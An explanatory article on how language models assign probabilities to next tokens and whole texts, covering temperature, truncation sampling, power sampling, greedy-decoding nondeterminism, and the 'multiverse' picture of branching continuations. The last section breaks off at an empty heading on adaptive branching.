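# Sampling, branching and the many possible continuations of a language model

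## What does a language model assign probabilities to?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the pick is random, the model can give different answers to the same question, all drawn from a single distribution over its possible answers, though a user normally sees only one. Engineers can sharpen or flatten this distribution, or draw from it many times and either take a vote among the answers or keep the best one. Further training can also shift the distribution.

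Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of an English text and used their success rate to put bounds on how unpredictable English is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers now train language models on essentially the same game, except that a model gives a probability for every possible next token rather than a guess.

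### Tokens and the sampling loop

A language model works on tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, in which the program starts with every character as its own token and then merges neighbouring pairs into larger tokens, following a fixed list of merge rules (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). The tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, keeps "thanks" whole but cuts the non-word "Thinging" into "T", "hing" and "ing". OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek ran its tokenizer over ordinary web text and counted an average of 4.79 characters per token.

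Given a text, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the next-token distribution, in which every token has a probability above zero and the probabilities sum to one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability is on one token, while after "The story begins with" it is spread over many. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses both examples and advises against the common phrase "predict the next best word". The network outputs the whole distribution, and choosing a word from it is a separate step that can follow different rules.

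The simplest rule is to draw the next token at random from the model's distribution. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into one piece for each token, with each piece as long as the token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the program picks the token whose piece it hits. The dart's position is an ordinary random number, and everything the system has learned about language is in the lengths of the pieces. The program appends the token to the text, the network computes a new distribution for the longer text, and this repeats until the program draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The resulting text is called a rollout.

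### What training does, and on which texts

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text. At each position in a passage, the network gives a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The training program calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Over trillions of tokens, this makes text like that in the training collection more probable. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in this objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical but doesn't show whether it is correct.

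At every position in this procedure, the network predicts the next token from the passage's own preceding text. If it gave a high probability to a wrong token, the program records the penalty and moves on to the next position with the right token in place. A base model therefore learns from existing text and never from its own rollouts, and nothing in its training rewards or punishes where a rollout ends up. When people later run the sampling loop, the network has to continue text that it partly generated itself, which it never did in training. Some developers vary this procedure. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 3.2 1B partly on the next-token scores of two larger models, but it attached those scores to the tokens of the training text, so the small model still didn't learn from its own rollouts.

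Few people use a base model. Post-training is any later training that changes its behaviour, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek list the stages for OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute trained the base model on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it further on a second mixture of text. The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction but on examples of the behaviour the developers want. Direct preference optimization followed, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model's own rollouts enter its training: the model produces rollouts, a program checks whether each one has solved the task, and training makes the successful ones more probable.

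After post-training, a model still takes a text and returns a next-token distribution, and the same loop uses it to generate text. A conversation with an assistant is also a single growing text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the usual construction, in which the software starts with a preamble about the assistant, adds what the user has typed, lets the model continue, and then appends the user's next message. The prompt is all the text present when generation starts, and all the probabilities are conditional on it.

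### From single tokens to whole histories

A history is one complete text, from the prompt to its end, together with the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule, that probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, up to and including the end-of-text token.

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × P(end | w₁ … wₙ)

For example, suppose a toy model generates two tokens. The first is a (probability 0.6) or b (0.4). After a, the second is x (0.4), y (0.3) or z (0.3). After b, the second is x (0.9) or y (0.1). The text always ends after the second token, so the last factor is 1. There are five possible histories.

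| History | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| ay | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| az | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| bx | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| by | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Here it takes a, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, then x, which gives ax a probability of 0.24. The most probable history is bx, at 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because a is the more probable first token, but the probability after a is split three ways, while one continuation of b is nearly certain. Choosing the most probable token at each step therefore need not produce the most probable text. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, would find bx in this example if it kept two. With a real vocabulary, which has a hundred thousand candidates at every step, it can only approximate the most probable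 text.

Random drawing, unlike greedy decoding, produces each history at a rate equal to its probability. The first dart lands on b in 40 per cent of runs, and the second lands on x in 90 per cent of those, so 36 per cent of rollouts are bx, which is exactly its probability. The same holds for the other four histories. Aboulalaâ shows that drawing one token at a time from the unaltered next-token distributions always produces an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts, without first listing the texts or computing their probabilities. Applying a temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens each next-token distribution before the draw, breaks this equality.

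A language model together with its sampling loop can be called a *simulator*, because it can generate many different characters and processes. A character or process that appears in one generated text is a *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*). Both terms come from the 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds adopt them to distinguish the properties of a character from those of the system that generates it.

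### Why every long transcript is improbable

The product of many probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so logarithms are easier to work with. The surprisal of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, their surprisals add. In the toy model, *b* has 1.32 bits and *x* after *b* has 0.15, so *bx* has 1.47. The rarest history, *by*, has 4.64 bits.

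Entropy is the probability-weighted average surprisal of a distribution. It measures how uncertain the outcome is before sampling. In the toy model, the first token has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the second has 1.57 bits after *a* and 0.47 bits after *b*. The whole history has an entropy of 2.10 bits, which is the first token's 0.97 bits plus the weighted average of the second token's two entropies (0.6 × 1.57 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 1.13).

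Scheibner, Smith and Bialek measured surprisal and entropy for four models on real texts. Surprisal measures how well a model predicted the token that actually followed, and entropy measures how spread out its distribution was. Given long stretches of preceding text, average surprisal and average entropy were nearly equal for three of the models. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, entropy was systematically lower than surprisal, so its distributions were narrower than its success at predicting those texts justified. A model's entropy therefore describes the model's distribution and is only a rough guide to how predictable the text is.

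A text of 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 bits per token has a total surprisal of 200 bits and a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. An average of 2 bits is plausible. In long web texts, the three physicists found surprisals that imply less than half a bit per character, which is under 2.4 bits per token at 4.79 characters per token. The average is higher for poetry and near the beginning of a text, where the model has little context.

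Every long transcript is extremely improbable, including the dull ones. A chatbot's strange answer may have had one chance in 10 to the power of 60 of appearing, but that fact is uninformative, because any particular polite answer of the usual kind has a probability of about the same size. Running the model again cannot verify the number, since the same long text will in practice never come up twice. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the number, which is useful for comparing two given texts but not for forecasting what the model will produce.

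A class of transcripts has a usable probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of its members. In the toy model, the two histories that end in x have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60, although neither reaches 0.4 alone. For a real model, the class might be all answers that name Paris, or all programs that pass a given test. Such a class has too many members to add up one by one, but its probability is easy to estimate as the share of a few hundred sampled rollouts that belong to it.

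Coin tossing shows how much the class matters. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which turns up about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is far less probable, at about 8 in a quadrillion, but there are some 17 trillion such sequences, and together they make up 13 per cent of all outcomes. Aboulalaâ uses a coin of this kind to explain why a random draw almost never yields the most probable text. The draw instead yields a member of the *typical set*, the large collection of sequences whose surprisal per token is close to the entropy.

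The most probable text can even be absurd. If a model gives the end-of-text token a probability of one in a thousand at the very start, the empty answer has a surprisal of about 10 bits. That makes it far more probable than any 100-token answer with a surprisal of 200 bits, because its probability has only one factor. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) recounts a 2019 result by Stahlberg and Byrne, in which an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty one. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports the same for a translation model and a story model on a large fraction of inputs. It also reports that the most probable output *of a given length* was almost always good, which suggests that much of the problem comes from comparing short texts with long ones.

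The models rarely produced these empty outputs when sampled at random. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports an experiment with 1,000 random samples per input. At most a third of the inputs had any empty translations among their samples, and those that did had only 1.2 on average. For many inputs, the translation chosen by beam search was also missing from the samples. In the hardest setting, with little training data and test sentences from another domain, it appeared for fewer than one input in ten. These translation models were much smaller than today's systems, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models. The arithmetic of short and long texts still applies, and according to Aboulalaâ, developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

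Even a single string is a class of this kind, because different token sequences can spell the same characters. Vieira, Liu and colleagues found hundreds of ways to spell "Hello, world". The tokenizer produces only one of these sequences, the canonical one, so the others never appear in training. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, though, so the others still get a little probability. Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. It also estimates the sum by sampling and finds that the canonical sequence accounts for nearly all of it, so in practice it is reasonable to use that sequence's probability for the string.

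### Do the probabilities of all finite texts sum to one?

In the toy model, the probabilities of the finite texts sum to one, because every history stops after two tokens. A real model stops only when it samples the end-of-text token, and it is not obvious that it always will. If there is some chance that sampling never stops, the probabilities of the finite texts sum to less than one.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every next-token distribution sums to one but the probabilities of all finite texts do not. The model has two words and starts with the first. After the first word, it repeats that word with probability 0.7, moves to the second word with probability 0.2, and ends the text with probability 0.1. After the second word, it can only repeat the second word. The finite texts therefore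 have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + …, which is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. The remaining two thirds is the probability that the text never ends. If the model instead ended the text with probability 0.1 each time the second word appeared, the finite texts would have a total probability of one.

Du and colleagues call a model *tight* if the probabilities of its finite texts sum to one. A positive chance of ending at every step does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, the probability of ending after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which shrinks so quickly that the probabilities of the finite texts sum to only about 0.70. If the probability of ending shrinks slowly, like 1/(t + 1), the model is tight. In general, a model is tight exactly when the sum of its chances of ending at each step, given that the text has not ended yet, grows without limit, or when one of those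 chances equals 1.

Du and colleagues prove that every language model built on a Transformer, the architecture of practically all large language models, is tight as long as its number of layers is fixed. The proof uses the fact that the internal vectors of such a network stay within a bounded region however long the text grows. The scores are therefore bounded too, so the probability that softmax assigns to the end-of-text token always stays above some fixed positive minimum. If that minimum is one in a thousand, the chance that the model is still generating after 10,000 tokens is at most about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The theorem does not give the size of the minimum, so a tight model may still produce extremely long texts. In practice, a length limit cuts such texts off before they end.

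The guarantee also covers only draws from the model's own distribution. Du and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can run forever on a tight model. In the repaired two-word example, it picks the first word every time, because that word's probability of 0.7 is always the largest. Their proof relies on softmax giving every token a probability above zero, so it does not extend to distributions in which some tokens have zero probability. A sampling method that removes improbable tokens before the draw creates such distributions, and the end-of-text token may be among those removed.

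## What do temperature and truncation change?

Software that runs a language model can alter each next-token distribution before drawing a token. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less unequal, and truncation sampling sets some of them to zero. Both settings act on one token at a time, so their effect on whole texts is not obvious.

### Temperature

To apply a temperature T, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their total so that they sum to one.

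p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T), where v runs over the whole vocabulary

The program divides the network's scores by the temperature T before it applies softmax. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. If one token is 2.5 times as probable as another at T = 1, it is 6.25 times as probable at T = 0.5 and about 1.6 times as probable at T = 2.

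As T falls towards 0, these ratios grow without limit and the most probable token ends up with all of the probability. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T, so programs use greedy decoding when T is set to 0. As T grows, every ratio approaches 1. In the limit, every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely, and the output would be noise.

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability, and at any T above 0 it never reduces a token's probability to zero. Every history that is possible at T = 1 therefore stays possible, though it may become so rare that nobody ever sees it.

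### Four ways to remove tokens

Truncation sampling makes some continuations impossible. Suppose a model is continuing "The weather today is" and gives all of its probability to six tokens. The table shows how two temperatures and four truncation methods change that distribution.

| Next token | Model | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k (3) | Nucleus (0.95) | Min-p (0.15) | Locally typical (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
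| sunny | 0.50 | 0.791 | 0.317 | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.556 | 0 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.625 |
| cold | 0.12 | 0.046 | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.375 |
| warm | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0 |
| wet | 0.06 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| strange | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, here three, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling, which most programs label top-p, adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches p. The first four tokens add up to 0.90 and the fifth brings the total to 0.96, so p = 0.95 keeps five. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.15, the cut-off is 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075, which keeps "warm" and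 removes "wet".

Locally typical sampling applies the idea of the typical set to single steps. It ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy of the distribution, which is 2.05 bits here, and adds them in that order until their total probability reaches a threshold. "Cloudy" comes first, with a surprisal of 2.32 bits, followed by "cold" at 3.06 bits and "sunny" at 1 bit. "Cloudy" and "cold" have a total probability of 0.32, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes "sunny", even though it is the most probable token. At a threshold of 0.95, the set would include "sunny".

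The methods differ most when the probability is concentrated on very few tokens or spread over many. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is", top-k with k = 3 still keeps two other tokens, while nucleus sampling at 0.95 and min-p at 0.15 both keep only "Paris". If instead a hundred tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, top-k keeps 3 of them, nucleus sampling keeps 95 and min-p keeps all 100.

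A text becomes impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the kept set at its step. Top-k rules out texts with a token ranked below the top k, nucleus sampling rules out texts with a token from the improbable tail, and min-p rules out texts with a token that is too improbable relative to the most likely one. Locally typical sampling can rule out texts for being too predictable, such as "The weather today is sunny" in the table.

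Truncation can remove even the most probable history. In the toy model of two-token texts, nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 keeps only *a* at the first step, so the most probable history, *bx*, can no longer occur.

Small cuts add up over a long text. If nucleus sampling removes 4 per cent of the probability at each of 100 steps, as it does in the table, only 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7 per cent, of the model's unaltered rollouts would consist entirely of permitted tokens. In many of the other rollouts, the forbidden token is a harmless unusual word. In others it is a mistake that sends the rest of the text off course, which truncation is meant to prevent.

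Researchers disagree about which method gives the best text, especially about min-p. Nguyen and co-authors proposed it, and *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer and co-authors, 2025) argues that its benefits were exaggerated. The methods are hard to compare because they overlap. In the weather example, top-k with k = 4, nucleus sampling at 0.85 and min-p at 0.15 all keep the same four tokens. One method can easily seem better than another because an experimenter tuned its setting more carefully.

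### Tempering tokens and tempering whole histories

Applying a temperature of 0.5 to every token is not the same as applying it to the whole text. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the contrary belief a common misconception. In the toy model, tempering each token as the program draws it gives a different distribution from squaring the probabilities of the five finished histories and rescaling them.

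| History | Model | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole history at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.24 | 0.326 | 0.227 |
| ay | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| az | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| bx | 0.36 | 0.304 | 0.511 |
| by | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Sampling each token at T = 0.5 makes *ax* more likely than *bx*, although *bx* is more likely under the original model. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole sequences keeps *bx* more likely and widens the gap.

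Per-token tempering squares the total probability of each first token, which gives 0.6² = 0.36 for *a* and 0.4² = 0.16 for *b*. Whole-history tempering squares the probability of each history, then adds the squares for histories that share a first token. This gives 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.122 for *a* and 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131 for *b*. Whole-history tempering therefore makes *b* the slightly more probable first token, because most of *b*'s probability is in a single history.

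*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this. The correct next-token weight is the tempered probability times a correction factor, which is the sum of the powered probabilities of all possible continuations. In the toy model, the factor is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 after *a* and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after *b*. The weights are therefore 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.122 for *a* and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 for *b*, the same as before.

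The correction can also favour the leading token. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the leading token *a* has one nearly certain continuation, while *b* has two equally likely ones. At T = 0.5, *b* has probability 0.308 under per-token tempering and 0.213 under whole-history tempering.

For a real model, nobody can compute the factor exactly, because it is a sum over every possible continuation. Per-token tempering takes little compute because it leaves the factor out.

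### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

Karan and Du asked whether whole-history sharpening improves a model's reasoning without further training. The idea depends on the model's more probable solutions also being more often correct. Their target, the *power distribution*, raises the probability of each whole history to a power α. They chose α = 4, which corresponds to T = 0.25.

They approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples from a distribution whose total is unknown. Their program draws a block of 192 tokens at T = 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text, redraws everything after it, and compares the new version with the old one. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two powered probabilities, corrected for how likely the program was to propose each version. The unknown total is the same for both versions,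 so it cancels. After ten attempts, the program adds another block and repeats the process, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

The tests used three modestly sized models and, among other tasks, 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The cells below give the percentage of correct answers at T = 1, with each token sampled at T = 0.25, and with power sampling, in that order.

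| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 69.0 / 74.8 | 32.9 / 51.2 / 57.3 | 27.8 / 35.3 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 62.8 / 70.6 | 32.9 / 52.4 / 62.2 | 27.8 / 30.3 / 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 / 47.8 / 50.8 | 21.3 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 27.3 / 29.3 / 36.4 |

On MATH500, whole-history sharpening raised the first model's score by 25 points over plain sampling, bringing it close to the 78.5 per cent that the model reached after reinforcement learning. Ordinary low temperature accounts for 19 of those 25 points, and for more than 60 per cent of the gain with each model. Whole-history sharpening adds 3 to 8 points beyond low temperature, depending on the model.

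Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for an average answer of 679 tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of redraws per block up to ten, then levelled off. It changed little for α above 2.

Much of the later work in 2026 tried to reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) keeps a population of partial texts, extends them in parallel, and occasionally replaces those with low weights by copies of those with high weights. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the model's own at a small number of clustered, high-entropy positions. Their sampler concentrates its redraws there and skips the stretches where the next token is nearly certain.

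In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) conclude that these programs search for probable texts and hardly respond to the value of α. They ran Power-SMC with 64 partial texts at α = 4. Within 64 tokens of each reset, about 8 of the texts carried nearly all of the weight, and by the end the remaining texts came from only 6 distinct beginnings. Karan and Du's method has a related fault, since at high α it accepts a redraw more or less whenever the new text is more probable.

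They supported this with a much simpler procedure, which runs 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most probable and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 per cent of MATH500, against 70.6 per cent for Power-SMC and 63.1 per cent for low temperature alone. These results suggest that the gains are real but come from picking probable texts, and don't depend on sampling correctly from the power distribution.

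The gains may not carry over to harder problems either. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's procedure with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the procedure scored 10.0 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 and slightly below greedy decoding at 11.1 per cent. On the 30 problems from 2025, it beat ordinary sampling by 13.8 to 9.6 per cent but only matched greedy decoding. These accuracy results are inconclusive because the sets are small and the scores are low. The increase in broken outputs was large, however. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

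### Why the most probable text can be a bad one

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, at α = 4, to see what would happen if a program did reach it. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 75.4 per cent for low-temperature sampling. Training collapsed for the base version, whose outputs became far too short to be useful.

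This collapse happens because each long answer has a tiny probability, and raising probabilities to a power shrinks the smallest ones by the largest factor. Suppose again that an empty answer has a probability of one in a thousand, and that the model spreads the rest evenly over 2²⁰⁰ longer answers. Raising every probability to the fourth power gives the empty answer a weight of 10⁻¹² and all the longer answers together a weight of 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸¹. After rescaling, practically every answer is empty. Real models spread their probability much less evenly, so some longer answers would keep a substantial share, but the distribution would still shift towards short texts.

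Lowering the per-token temperature has the opposite effect at the first step. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.001 there and the leading token has 0.5, the leading token is 500 times as probable. At T = 0.25 it becomes about 60 billion times as probable, so this method almost eliminates empty answers, even though it takes less compute and is less clean mathematically.

As α grows without limit, the power distribution puts all of its probability on the single most probable text, known as the *mode*. Machine translation researchers found problems with the mode years before anyone tried power sampling on chat models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search on an entire English–German test set and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search produced usable translations because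 it missed the most probable one in most cases, even when it kept 100 partial texts at once. They wrote that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". Setting a minimum length removed the empty translations, and they traced the problem to a general bias towards short outputs. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) confirmed the search errors for German–English, where beam search still missed the most probable translation about 20 per cent of the time at very large beam sizes.

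Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a massive failure of the models. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* puts more of the blame on the goal of finding the most probable output. Random samples from translation models matched various statistics of human translations well, while beam search outputs strayed from them. The most probable translations also had so little total probability that which one ranked first was essentially arbitrary. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.0012 and the next hundred have around 0.0011 each, a slight change in training could put a different one first, and none of them is typical of the model's output.

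The paper recommends rules that use the whole distribution, such as *minimum Bayes risk* decoding, in which a program draws many translations and keeps the one most similar to the others on average. This method is related to majority voting. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) states that the older approach, searching for the most probable output, should be used only if that output, the mode, can be trusted. The mode can often be trusted for a question with a one-word answer, but there is much less reason to trust it for a long text, where any single wording has a tiny share of the probability.

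### Temperature 0 and the "real" answer

Text produced at temperature 0 is not simply the model's answer with the randomness removed, because greedy decoding follows a single branch, which need not give the most common kind of answer. Suppose that in the toy model *ax* is the only history that answers "yes" to some question, and the other four answer "no". Greedy decoding always produces *ax*, so it always answers "yes", even though the model answers "no" in 76 per cent of its rollouts.

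A greedy answer may well be good. In Karan and Du's tests, low temperature raised accuracy on all three sets of problems. But a single greedy answer doesn't show how often the model would have answered differently, and a user who gets the same "yes" ten times at temperature 0 learns no more about this than from the first "yes".

In practice the ten answers may differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

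The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for language models, since the same batch of requests gives exactly the same numbers every time. The rounding differences are tiny and can change a greedy choice only where the two leading tokens are almost tied. Once a choice changes, the texts differ, and so do all the later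 distributions.

The laboratory rewrote the routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines were slower. A test workload on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for a version built into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed of a request, so that draws at higher temperatures repeat exactly too. This makes an experiment reproducible, but the reproduced text is still a single draw.

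### Who can still change these settings?

The companies behind the best-known models have been removing these settings. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, don't offer that level, so their users can't set a temperature or read token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

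Google has made a similar change in its smaller Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash that sets the temperature to 0 and also sets top-p, top-k and a seed. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the next version ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. The developer Vincent Schmalbach points out in a blog post that an old program that sets the temperature to 0 still runs without an error, so its owner may not notice that the setting no longer has any effect.

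Anthropic removed its sampling settings in stages. In its 2025 migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to use temperature or top-p but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't accept temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter now ignores these values for Opus 4.7. A developer who sent requests under Anthropic's new rules reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that any non-default value produces an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same removal for Claude Sonnet 5.

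Anyone who runs an open model such as OLMo 2 or Qwen3 on their own hardware still has the full next-token distribution and can apply any setting to it. When the developer of a closed model has removed these controls, outside researchers can only sample from the distribution as the developer has shaped it. They can still estimate the share of each kind of answer under the developer's settings by running the model repeatedly, but they can't separate the effect of those settings from the probabilities the network computed.

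## Why is the tree of continuations compared to a multiverse?

Many rollouts from the same prompt form a tree. They all start with the prompt and split into separate branches where they draw different tokens, and each branch can split again at any later token. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, called such a tree a multiverse and described language models as "multiverse generators".

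The comparison comes from quantum mechanics, which gives a probability for each possible outcome of a measurement but doesn't determine which one will occur. In the usual textbook account, the measurement "collapses" these possibilities into one. In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every outcome occurs instead, each in its own branch of the world, and the branches then develop separately. The people in a branch see one outcome and remember one past. In Reynolds and McDonell's comparison, the text so far is the present state of a world, the model is the law that governs what can happen next, and each possible next token starts a branch. Someone who reads a single transcript is like a person in a single branch.

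The blog post *A note on semiotic physics* quotes Janus, who compares sampling to collapse and the generated text to an Everett branch. This mixes two rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, since Everett's many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. An ordinary chatbot fits the collapse picture better, because the program draws one token and never computes what would have followed the others, even though they also had probabilities. A tree of texts exists only if software goes back and generates the other continuations.

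Shanahan and colleagues also describe sampling as a collapse, but they add that a user with a suitable interface can return to the points where a story divided and explore the alternatives. They apply the same picture to characters. In their view, a chatbot maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and each new line narrows that distribution. They support this with an argument about the game of twenty questions.

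### Uncertainty about the present and about the future

Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two reasons why continuations differ. Suppose the prompt is "The princess heard a knock and put her hand on the bolt." The prompt leaves out who is knocking. It is a messenger in some continuations and a soldier in others. Somebody is already standing outside in the story, so these branches give different versions of the present that the prompt describes. Reynolds and McDonell call this *interpretational* multiplicity.

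Among the continuations where a messenger is at the door, the princess opens the door in some and walks away in others. These branches start from the same present and differ in what happens next, which is *dynamic* multiplicity.

Most outcomes involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the visitor is a messenger in 60 per cent of continuations, and the princess opens the door to him in 90 per cent of those. In the other 40 per cent the visitor is a soldier, and she opens the door in a quarter of them. The door then opens in 0.54 + 0.10 = 64 per cent of all continuations, so the entropy of whether it opens is 0.94 bits. Once the visitor is known, the average entropy falls to 0.61 bits. A little over a third of the uncertainty comes from the unstated present, and the rest from what the princess might do. A writer can remove the first part by adding "The king's messenger stood outside" to the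 prompt.

The sampling loop does not separate the two kinds, because both come from the same random draws of tokens. A reader has to sort them by checking whether two branches disagree about something that was already true when the prompt ended.

This distinction also exposes a weakness in treating a text as the state of a world. *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, a post by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others, expresses the comparison in formulas and treats each token as a state of a physical system. One commenter objected that a text shows only a small part of the situation it describes. A story about a princess may never mention the colour of her dress, so the text fits many possible situations and rules some out as it grows. The commenter also asked what happens if the model describes a blue dress and the user then calls it red. Unlike a physical world, a text can contradict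 its own past in this way, and the model then has to continue from the contradiction.

### Adaptive branching

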